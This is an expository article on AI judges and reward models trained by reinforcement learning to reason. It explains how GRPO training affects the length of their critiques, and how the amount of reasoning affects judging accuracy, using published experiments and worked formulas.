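# Overthinking in AI judges and reward models trained by reinforcement learning to reason

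## What a reasoning judge is and how reinforcement learning trains it

A judge is a language model that evaluates another model's response and gives a verdict. The verdict may name the better of two responses, assign a score, or declare an answer correct or incorrect. Developers use judges to rank models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to train other models by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A short program can score the answer to an arithmetic problem but not a letter of condolence, so developers use a judge to score tasks like the letter. The model that learns from the judge's rewards is called the policy.

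In 2025 several research groups began to train the judges themselves by reinforcement learning. They borrowed the method from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Such a judge writes a critique, meaning its reasoning about the responses, before it gives a verdict. The critique includes any thinking hidden from users, and papers also call the critique thoughts, a thinking trace or a chain of thought. Published results mostly show that these judges match human or reference labels more often than the models they started from. Higher agreement doesn't establish whether the critiques also improve. Overthinking in a judge means reasoning beyond the point where it helps, which can lead to needless length, lower accuracy or unfounded criticism.

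### From a single number to a written critique

The older tool is the scalar reward model. Its builders take a language model and, as *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes, replace the layer that produces text with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of responses that carry a label for the better one, so as to widen the margin between the two scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

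$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. If the two scores differ by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Scalar models are direct and often accurate, but their scores come with no explanation. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) suspect that this opacity also limits the models' performance on comparisons that require reasoning.

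A generative reward model keeps the ordinary text output. It writes a critique, and the training system extracts the reward from that text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the judge DeepSeek-GRM, also describes a semi-scalar type that writes a critique and outputs a separate number.

Judges also differ in how many responses they evaluate at once. A pointwise judge scores each response separately. A pairwise judge compares two responses and picks one, so handling more than two requires a tournament. For $n$ candidates, a knockout takes $n-1$ comparisons and a full round robin takes $n(n-1)/2$. Pairwise judges also have position bias, a tendency to change the verdict when the two responses swap places. A pointwise judge avoids this because it reads one response at a time, but it can give two responses the same score.

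*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes explicit reasoning before the score as a way to make supervision better and more transparent, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, value the explanation as feedback in its own right. Writing critiques also makes repeated sampling useful. A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, whereas DeepSeek-GRM can write many different critiques of it, and Liu and colleagues add up the resulting scores.

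The remaining argument is accuracy, which *Reward Reasoning Model* tests fairly directly. It compares its judges with a control called DirectJudge, which has the same starting model and training data but gives its verdict without any reasoning. Both were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. In the benchmark's reasoning category, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 90.0 and DirectJudge scored 79.5. On safety prompts, the reasoning judge did worse, scoring 80.7 to DirectJudge's 85.5, so the gain from reasoning evidently depends on what the judge has to assess.

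### One training step in J1

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives a simple example of the procedure. It trains two general chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to be judges, using about 22,000 pairs of responses. About 17,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers. The team reused the pairs from an earlier judge called EvalPlanner. No human has to compare the responses, because one in each pair was deliberately created to be worse.

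For a MATH problem, the worse response is a sampled solution that ends in the wrong answer. For a WildChat request, a language model writes a "noisy" variant of the request and responds to the variant. The response may be fluent and even good, but it answers a different question. For example, if a user asked for a vegetarian dinner for four, the variant might drop the word "vegetarian" and the response might suggest chicken. The response is labeled worse because of how it was produced, so the label is weak evidence about quality when the change to the request hardly affects the answer.

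Each training step then runs as follows.

1. The judge receives the request, both responses and an instruction to reason before it names A or B. The instruction asks for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where useful, a reference answer of the judge's own.
2. The judge writes several critiques of the same pair, each ending in a verdict. J1 samples five, with a setting that lets them differ from one another.
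3. A rule compares each verdict with the label. A match earns a reward of 1 and a miss earns 0.
4. An update makes the critiques that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

J1 puts every pair of responses in the batch in both orders, and one variant rewards the judge only if it is right both times. A pointwise variant learns from the same pairs, but it scores each response separately from 0 to 10 and is rewarded when the better response gets the higher score.

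J1's basic reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends on whether the verdict matches the label, whatever the critique contains. A critique of several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gets a single number. A critique reward would also depend on the quality of the critique. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe outcome-level rewards as zero at every token until the last one. They attribute the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which parts of an output deserve the reward, to this sparsity.

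### The update: GRPO

The update in the fourth step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for models that solve mathematical problems. The previous standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate how well an output should do. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's average reward as its baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of several answers to a single question.

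For $G$ critiques of the same pair, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of critique $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token of the critique and the verdict receives that same value.

If a judge writes eight critiques of one pair and six reach the right verdict, the rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$. Each of the six right critiques gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577$, and each of the two wrong ones gets $(0 - 0.75)/0.433 = -1.732$, which is three times as large in the opposite direction.

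Suppose one of the six correct critiques picked the better response for a bad reason. Every token in it still gets +0.577, including the tokens that state the bad reason. Similarly, if one of the two wrong critiques analysed both responses soundly and made its only mistake in the last line, every token in it still gets −1.732. A judge's spurious correctness is the share of its correct verdicts that rest on a critique missing the real reason. An outcome-only reward does not directly penalize it.

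In general, if a share $p$ of the critiques reach the right verdict, each right one gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If only one of eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean and the pair contributes nothing, so the learning signal comes from pairs on which the critiques reach different verdicts.

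The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages either. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. In the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts and saw slightly worse results on five of six test sets. If the reward took only two values, this change should have had no effect under the formula, so the difference probably came from variation between runs or some detail of the implementation.

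The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{u_{i,1} + u_{i,2} + \dots + u_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}$$

where token $t$ of output $i$ contributes

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

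Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th output, including both critique and verdict, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current judge $\pi_\theta$ assigns to token $t$, divided by the probability under the slightly older version that generated it. Training pushes the ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. Clipping removes any gain from pushing the ratio more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in that direction. The last term penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the starting model, and developers choose the penalty's strength $\beta$. The J1 team set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the smaller judge and zero for the larger.

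Dividing by $|o_i|$ averages over the tokens of each output before averaging across the group. A critique of 1,000 tokens therefore carries the same total weight as one of 250, but each of its tokens counts a quarter as much. In the worked example, each token of a wrong critique receives −0.0069 if the critique has 250 tokens and −0.0017 if it has 1,000.

Not every paper on a judge includes the division by length in its formula. The objectives in *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) omit it. Liu and colleagues report using the original setting of GRPO, and the J1 paper names the method without writing out an objective. The division still appears in recent work such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical tool use that omits the penalty for drift. The code that ran may differ from the printed formula, but any explanation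 of critique length that depends on this division is better supported for some judges than for others.

### Five other recipes

JudgeLRM, RM-R1, the Reward Reasoning Model, DeepSeek-GRM and Think-J all apply GRPO to sampled critiques and take their main training signal from agreement with a label. The rest of their training differs, and some begin with a warm-up, which is supervised training on written examples of judging before reinforcement learning. In the table, "distilled" describes a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and B stands for billions of parameters.

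| Judge | Starting model | Warm-up on written examples | Reward | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, by Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B or 7B | None | Points for format, ranking, exact scores and confidence | Reasoning, then two scores from 1 to 10 |
| RM-R1, by Chen and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-Instruct or distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | About 8,700 examples from stronger models for the Instruct start; none for the distilled start | +1 or −1 | Rubric or own solution, comparison, then A or B |
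| *Reward Reasoning Model* | Distilled Qwen, 7B or 32B | None | +1 or −1 | Long reasoning, then a choice between two responses |
| DeepSeek-GRM, by Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B | Sampled critiques, filtered for agreement with the label | +1 or −1 | Principles, critique, then a score from 1 to 10 per response |
| Think-J, by Huang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 or Llama-3, instruct versions | 707 examples from DeepSeek-R1, with the long reasoning cut | 1 or 0 for the verdict, plus terms for format and preference strength | Short reasoning, verdict, strength from 1 to 3 |

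JudgeLRM has the most elaborate reward. An output gets 2 points for ranking the responses as the label does and loses 1.5 otherwise. It can get up to 1 more point for matching the labelled scores, 1 for correct format, and 0.2 if the gap between its two scores is at least as wide as the labelled gap, for a maximum of 4.2. Because too wide a gap gets the same 0.2 as an exact one, the reward slightly favours overstatement. Huang and colleagues met a stronger version of this problem. When they tried finer numerical scores, the scores drifted to the extremes, so they settled on the three-step scale of strength. The JudgeLRM reward depends only on tags and numbers, not on the reasoning, so it is still an outcome-only reward.

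Warm-ups before reinforcement learning are popular, but it is unclear how much they help. The RM-R1 paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but in its own comparison with matched prompts, the 32B judge averaged 90.8 on RewardBench without the warm-up and only slightly more, 91.4, with it. In the Think-J results, the effect depended on the kind of example used. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning and then an explanation that summarizes it, and Huang and colleagues kept only the explanation. After online reinforcement learning, their 8B Llama judge scored 84.1 on RewardBench with this shortened warm-up, 80.8 with no warm-up and 78.7 with the full text. In an offline version of the training, which learns from prepared pairs of good and bad critiques, the full text did help a little.

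For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues sampled critiques and kept those whose scores agreed with the label. Since models kept failing on some items, the team also sampled critiques with the right answer in the prompt. Given the answer, the models sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The team saw this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, where the judge has to reach the verdict without seeing the right answer.

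CompassJudger-2 falls just outside this category. Zhang and colleagues also check verdicts against labels, but they use the check to select written judgments for the model to imitate, and they add a loss at the position of the verdict. The selection removes critiques with wrong verdicts from the training data, whereas GRPO keeps them and trains the judge to make whatever they contain less likely.

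### Trained judges and prompted judges

A trained judge is a model whose critiques and verdicts have been optimised by reinforcement learning on judging tasks. A prompted judge is a general model asked to judge but not trained to.

Most of the strong prompted judges are also reasoning models, and reinforcement learning is a large part of how they learned to reason. Pan and colleagues credit the success of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's models with establishing it as a way to fine-tune for reasoning. These models were trained on tasks other than judging, mainly problems with checkable answers. So when Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the models on both sides had been through reinforcement learning, and the comparison was between kinds of training. If a judge trained to judge writes shorter critiques or finds more faults than a prompted one, that isn't evidence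 about reinforcement learning in general.

The choice of starting model also makes it harder to tell what judge training changed. The Reward Reasoning Model and half of the RM-R1 family start from distilled models, which already imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A habit such as checking the same step three times may come from that imitation, and judge training may have strengthened it, weakened it or left it unchanged. The clearest test is to compare the same model before and after judge training. Few papers report that comparison for the critiques themselves, and much of the available evidence on doubt and length comes from models that solve problems, so it applies to judges only by analogy.

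### Three meanings of overthinking

Wasted length means critiques get longer while the verdicts stay equally accurate. To detect it, a researcher has to measure both length and accuracy at several points in training or at several limits on reasoning length. The harm is the extra compute, which adds up quickly when a judge writes a critique for every response a policy produces.

A stronger claim is that further reasoning lowers accuracy by turning right verdicts into wrong ones. Showing this requires running the same judge on the same test items with different amounts of reasoning. It isn't enough to find that long critiques end in wrong verdicts more often, because hard items produce both.

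Unfounded criticism faults a response for a problem it does not have. It can occur even in a short critique that leads to a correct verdict. In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues present a comparison of two lists of sickle-cell symptoms as an example of good judging. The critique faults one list for including "vision loss", which it describes as untypical of the disease, and the verdict matches the label. However, retinal damage is a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease and can cause vision loss. The verdict may well be right, but one of the criticisms behind it is doubtful, and counting correct verdicts would not reveal this.

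A single experiment can also look different under different measures. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues added a reward bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty for reaching the length limit. The 7B judge's agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set stayed at 78.28%, which suggests the extra length was merely wasted. However, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.05 to 71.34, so by that measure the judge seems to have become less accurate. Neither figure measures whether the longer critiques contained more invented faults.

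## Why critiques get longer or shorter during training

An outcome-only reward gives a judge the same credit for a right verdict whether it takes 100 tokens or 1,000, yet training with it can still change how long critiques are. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of such changes: the reward, which favors longer outputs when they are right more often, and the formula that turns rewards into updates. The paper's experiments use models that solve mathematical and visual problems, but the distinction matters for judges too. Accuracy should rise if critiques grow because of useful checking, but it need not if they grow because of the formula.

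### Checking that pays on hard pairs

Suppose a judge compares two solutions to an algebra problem and writes eight critiques. In four of them, it solves the problem again, using 600 tokens each time, and reaches the right verdict in three. In the other four, it only compares the explanations, using 300 tokens each time, and reaches the right verdict in one. Half of the critiques are right, so GRPO gives each right one an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to 3 − 1 = +2 for the critiques that solve the problem again and 1 − 3 = −2 for the others. The update makes the judge more likely to solve the problem again, and critiques get longer as a side effect.

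If all eight critiques of an easy pair are right, every advantage is zero, so the update doesn't discourage the extra 300 tokens. Solving the problem again earns more reward on hard pairs and isn't penalized on easy ones, so a judge that can't distinguish them may end up doing it on every pair. This is an inference from the formula, not a result from an experiment on judges.

Whitehouse and colleagues observe that critiques from J1, a trained judge, outline criteria, work out reference answers and re-evaluate whether each response is correct. The JudgeLRM paper, by Chen and colleagues, includes a critique of two sets of study notes on American history. The judge corrects one set's date for the country's founding from 1775 to 1776, and this error is a good reason for the verdict. Most of the critique's last two paragraphs then repeat that the other set is more specific. Both the check and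 the repetition lengthen the critique, and an outcome-only reward credits them equally.

### The division by length

*DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, $|o_i|$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a possible cause of longer outputs in models that solve problems.

Suppose two wrong critiques each have an advantage of −1, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000. Each token receives −1/200 = −0.005 in the short critique and −1/2,000 = −0.0005 in the long one. A model writes one token at a time, and at many points it can either continue or move on to the verdict. The penalty for moving on early in the short critique is therefore ten times the penalty for each token that prolonged the long one. Over many updates, short wrong critiques lose more probability than long wrong ones.

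When a verdict is right, dividing by the critique's length means that each token of a 200-token critique gains 0.005 and each token of a 2,000-token critique gains 0.0005, so the update favours short critiques. When the verdict is wrong, the tokens lose these amounts instead, so the update favours long ones.

Going back to Proximal Policy Optimization would not necessarily remove the problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that open-source code for that older method also divides by response length, even though the method's formula doesn't. The paper suggests that this habit comes from pretraining, where programmers pack text into fixed-length blocks and dividing by that length is harmless.

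Measurements on models that solve mathematical problems suggest a small effect. *R²PO* (2026) compares answers to 100 grade-school problems before training and after 100 steps of GRPO. Right answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong answers grew 5%, from 281 to 295. That fits the argument, but the model may have got different, harder problems wrong after training, which would raise the average even if its way of writing hadn't changed. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) tests a variant of GRPO that penalises long, low-reward outputs more heavily. The heavier penalty shortened wrong answers by only 1% to 3%, from an average of 748 tokens to 739 on one set of competition problems and from 781 to 759 on another.

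*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong solutions together produced longer outputs than training on right solutions alone, and attributes the difference to wrong answers growing disproportionately longer. The paper warns against taking longer outputs as a sign that a model has learned to reason. GRPO's length bias seems to matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used a version of GRPO that reduces this bias to repeat a comparison of right and wrong training examples, and found the same accuracy trends.

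### Does a high error rate make judges write more?

Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* that the division lengthens outputs most on hard training sets, because the model gets more of those problems wrong. If the same holds for judges, they would face lasting pressure toward longer critiques, because they continue to make many errors. After training, the 8B version of J1 still picked the worse response in 41% of pairs on PPE Correctness, a test built from problems with checkable answers. Some preference labels are also wrong, so even a very good judge would keep receiving penalties.

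The application to judges is an inference, and GRPO's own arithmetic weakens it. With six right critiques out of eight, the positive advantages add up to 6 × 0.577 = 3.46 and the negative ones to 2 × 1.732 = 3.46. In general, if a share $p$ of $G$ critiques is right, each side adds up to

$$G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If right and wrong critiques have similar lengths, the pull toward short right critiques is about as strong as the pull toward long wrong ones, whatever the error rate. Liu and colleagues also think the two pulls are roughly balanced in GRPO and that their effect on training is minor.

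Errors keep both pulls active. The quantity above is largest when half of the critiques are right and falls to zero when all are right or all are wrong, so noisy labels could keep a judge's updates from fading out. Critiques would not necessarily grow as a result. A judge might learn to write more when it is likely to be wrong and stop early when it is likely to be right, and its average length would then depend on how common each case is. Training the same judge with and without the division would test this directly, but neither the J1 nor the JudgeLRM experiments include that comparison.

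Chen and colleagues note that the GRPO implementation they used for JudgeLRM doesn't have this length bias. The critiques of both the 3B and the 7B judge still grew longer during training, so something other than the division must have caused the growth, at least in this judge. Possible causes include useful checking and repetition that nothing penalised.

### Starting habits, hard examples and token limits

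A judge that starts reinforcement learning with long critiques may keep writing them. The best measurements come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Xiao and colleagues compared R1-OneVision, which learned to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning before reinforcement learning, with the model it started from. On easy geometry problems, R1-OneVision's answers were longer (623 tokens instead of 318) and less accurate (69.5% instead of 72.7%). On hard problems, length also doubled, from 412 to 835 tokens, but accuracy rose from 5.5% to 10.2%. This comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra length to imitation, because the answers of models trained only with reinforcement learning changed in length by between −20% and +10%.

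Some trained judges also start from models that imitate long reasoning. The earlier comparisons for RM-R1 and Think-J measure accuracy, so they can't show how much each warm-up changed critique length.

The difficulty of the training examples also affects length. Xiao and colleagues divided a set of geometry problems into three levels according to how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Training only on the hard problems made answers much longer and barely improved accuracy, while training only on the easy ones made answers shorter and improved accuracy. The team attributes this partly to the division by length, but extra working also earns more reward on hard problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A developer who trains a judge only on difficult pairs may see the same growth in length, though this experiment didn't involve judges.

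A token limit discourages long critiques even when the reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct, because a critique that reaches the limit before giving a verdict can't earn the reward. JudgeLRM's training allowed 2,048 tokens of output. J1's allowed 4,096, roughly eight times the length at which its pairwise critiques settled, so that limit probably affected only an occasional, unusually long critique.

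### Published lengths of trained judges

The J1 and JudgeLRM papers both plot output length during training. Their text describes the final length or the direction of change, but doesn't give token counts for both the start and the end.

| Judge | Length during training | Result for starting model | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B, pairwise | Settled at around 500 tokens | 69.5% on RewardBench | 85.7% |
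| J1, 8B, pointwise | Typically 300 to 400 tokens | 42.9% on PPE Correctness | 53.8% |
| JudgeLRM, 3B | Rose with training | 68.50% agreement on PandaLM | 77.68% |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | Rose with training, to longer outputs than the 3B judge's | 63.96% agreement on PandaLM | 78.28% |

The accuracy gains are large, but they are measured only between the first and last versions of each judge. This comparison can't show whether longer critiques caused the gains, or whether the last hundred tokens contributed anything. Running one trained judge at different token budgets tests this more directly.

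The length of J1's critiques levels off during training, and Whitehouse and colleagues report that its reward also rose steadily and then levelled off. So J1 shows no sign of the unlimited growth in length that some papers describe in other models. The team says the pointwise judge writes shorter critiques because it doesn't compare responses. However, it uses more tokens than the pairwise judge to rank a pair, because it has to write two critiques, which total about 600 to 800 tokens compared with the pairwise judge's 500.

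An experiment with a variant of J1 comes close to showing that a judge's extra length can be wasted. In this preliminary experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for being less certain about its next token. The judge tended to write longer and more repetitive critiques, and its scores fell on all six test sets. The drop was small on RewardBench, from 85.7 to 84.1, and larger on FollowBenchEval, a test of responses to instructions with several constraints, from 48.3 to 42.4. The experiment doesn't establish that the extra length lowered the scores, because the bonus also made the judge's choices more random, which could have reduced accuracy by itself.

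The wording of the instruction seems to affect the content of critiques more than their accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version that was told to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. It performed about as well as the original, but the original's simpler instruction tended to produce richer critiques, with more reference answers and re-evaluations. They don't report critique lengths separately for the two versions.

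### Shorter outputs and collapse in other tasks

GRPO can shorten outputs too. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a program does when it runs, such as what it returns for a given input. They first trained the models to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. This taught the models useful knowledge about how programs run, but also made their answers long and repetitive. In one case, the model kept switching between treating an input as a list and as a string, and never gave an answer.

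During the GRPO stage that followed, average length fell while the mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8. The share of answers that exceeded the token limit dropped from about 35% to 5%. Tang and colleagues explain that GRPO's effect on length depends on the task, and that their model initially wrote many overlong answers, which training then discouraged. A judge whose warm-up made it verbose could show the same pattern, so a falling length curve may only mean that the judge has stopped exceeding the token limit.

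Collapse is more extreme, with outputs becoming so short that the model loses useful reasoning. Liu and colleagues observed it in a vision-language model trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. With all other settings equal, GRPO made the answers longer and GSPO made them steadily shorter.

They explain the change in length by the balance between right and wrong outputs in the update. GRPO clips individual tokens whose probability has changed too much, whereas GSPO computes a single ratio for the whole output and clips all of it, which removes many more tokens from the update. Developers often also set a looser upper limit for clipping, and in these runs that removed more wrong outputs than right ones. The right outputs then dominated the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

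The training data also affected length. Answers shrank sharply when GSPO trained on questions about charts, diagrams and science, but grew longer after the team added 17,000 competition mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues' remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each output's contribution by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. On a set of competition problems, it improved accuracy over GSPO by up to 2.9 percentage points for one text model and 6.9 for another. The trained judges described earlier use GRPO, so this loss of length would affect them only if their developers switched methods.

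Work on audio reasoning also treats collapse as a risk. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* that length settles at a stable value under their method, without collapsing or growing indefinitely. The model answers questions about recordings, and its reward combines a check of the final answer, a score for the reasoning and a penalty for length.

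### Length terms in the reward

A developer can also control length directly by adding a length term to the reward. The one clear test of this on a judge is the JudgeLRM bonus described earlier, which added 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. F1 dropped because recall fell from 75.74 to 69.19, while precision rose slightly, from 74.90 to 75.81. Chen and colleagues conclude that extra length, possibly from repetition, doesn't help a judge.

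GRPO makes such a bonus less predictable than it looks. If all eight critiques of a pair exceed 120 tokens, each receives 0.2 and the bonus has no effect. If only seven do, and the rewards are otherwise equal, GRPO divides the small difference in reward by the group's spread, which is also small. The short critique then gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had given the only wrong verdict among the eight.

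The same arithmetic applies to penalties for length. Yu and colleagues add the term

$$R_{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{|o|}{L}$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ a reference length, and they multiply the term by a small weight before adding it to the other rewards. They include it because their score for reasoning favours longer answers that satisfy more criteria. In an outcome-only setup, though, a term like this would be the only difference between critiques that all reach the right verdict. GRPO's normalisation would cancel its weight:

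$$A_i = \frac{\lambda S_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(S)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(S)} = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the length term for critique $i$ and $\lambda$ is its weight. Making $\lambda$ ten times smaller would leave these advantages unchanged. The same holds when every verdict is wrong, in which case training favors the shortest wrong critique. As a judge improves and its sampled verdicts agree on more pairs, a growing share of the updates would train it only to be brief.

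Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe this as a general weakness of rewards that add a separate length term. In their experiments, models trained with such rewards quickly learned to shorten their outputs and lost accuracy on the task, for every weight the team tried. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the reward instead:

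$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $R_i$ is the original reward, $\ell_i$ the length of output $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ the average length in its group and $\alpha$ the strength of the adjustment. The team uses $\alpha = 0.33$.

For a judge whose critiques average 500 tokens, a right verdict would earn 0.86 after 250 tokens, 0.75 after 500 and 0.60 after 1,000. A wrong verdict would earn 0 however short the critique. Length is measured against the group average, so critiques of a hard pair can run longer if the other critiques of that pair are long too. When every output in a group is right, the rewards differ only by length, and Li and colleagues leave such groups out of the update.

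They choose $\alpha$ so that a right output of average length almost never gets a negative advantage, but a much longer one can. Suppose that one right critique has 1,500 tokens and the other seven, five of which are right, have 357 each. The long critique gets a reward of 0.50 and the group average is 0.57, so the update discourages the long critique even though its verdict is right. That would be a mistake if the extra 1,100 tokens contained the only real check of the answer.

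Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, code and chat. The table gives scores, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The first three rows are for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the last is for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Starting model | After GRPO | After rescaled GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
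| MATH500, mathematics | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard, chat | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

On MATH500, ordinary GRPO added about 1,000 tokens without changing accuracy, so the extra length was wasted. On AIME, the same model's answers became shorter and more accurate, which shows that one training run can lengthen answers to some problems and shorten answers to others. The GRPO formula in Li and colleagues' paper doesn't divide by length, which again suggests that outputs can grow without that division. Rescaling lowered accuracy slightly on LiveCodeBench and raised it on the other three tests.

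A fixed length limit worked less well. In a comparison using a 1.5B model, Li and colleagues included a method that penalises any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy on MATH500 was close to GRPO's, at 86.5 against 87.2, but on AIME, where the harder problems needed longer answers, it was 32.5 against 41.0. A fixed limit on critiques could similarly reduce a judge's accuracy on difficult pairs without affecting its results on easy ones, so a test on easy pairs alone would miss the harm.

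None of these experiments trained a judge, and none of the rewards in the earlier table of judge recipes includes a penalty for length. Applying the rescaling to those judges would need care because RM-R1, the Reward Reasoning Model and DeepSeek-GRM give −1 for a wrong verdict. The length factor would change this to −0.75 for a wrong critique of average length and −0.60 for one twice as long, so the judge would learn to write more when it is wrong. Developers could avoid this by changing the rewards from +1 and −1 to 1 and 0 before rescaling, a change that does not affect ordinary GRPO.

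## What longer reasoning does to a judge's accuracy

The best-documented comparisons of short and long reasoning use prompted judges. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a similar test on a trained judge.

All of these comparisons measure a net effect. If extra reasoning turns a share $h$ of verdicts from wrong to right and a share $d$ from right to wrong, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = h - d$$

Average accuracy can rise even when a judge overthinks many individual items. A gain of 2 points could mean that reasoning corrected 2% of the verdicts and made none worse, or that it corrected 10% and turned another 8% from right to wrong.

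### Judging with the answer key

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Two models, one of them also a judge, had each answered about 32,400 questions from eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge marked these 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. A program supplied the reference labels by comparing the answers with the answer key.

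Judges could write up to 10 tokens in the quick setting, enough for a one-word verdict, and up to 8,192 in the long setting. Thirteen judges ran in both settings. The other three ran only in the long setting because they always reason before answering and would have used up the 10 tokens before giving a verdict.

Of the 13 judges, 8 were more accurate with quick verdicts on mathematics, and 8 were more accurate with long reasoning on general reasoning tasks. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the task and not on the model's capability. However, in the test-by-test results, only four judges did better with quick verdicts on mathematics and with long reasoning on general tasks. Four did better with quick verdicts on both, four did better with long reasoning on both, and one did better with long reasoning on mathematics and quick verdicts on general tasks.

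The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on the judge's size. On mathematics, five of the six judges with 3 billion parameters or fewer became more accurate with reasoning, while all seven larger ones became less accurate.

On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B gained the most from reasoning, with accuracy rising from 71.43% to 94.55%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this gain to the several steps needed to resolve a pronoun, but the prompt had already given the judge the right answer. The difficulty may instead have been in matching the labels, since WinoGrande numbers its options 1 and 2 and the team's program has to convert these to A and B.

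Qwen3-4B's quick score on this test also looks unusually low, because the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.87% with 10 tokens and the larger Qwen3-8B scored 93.84%. In a separate experiment, the team added one of six short role descriptions, such as a supportive teacher or a safety auditor, to the prompt. Each role raised Qwen3-4B's quick accuracy across the eight tests, from 87.56% to between 88.35% and 89.74%. The model scored 87.81% with long reasoning and no role. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from a quick prompt that didn't suit this model.

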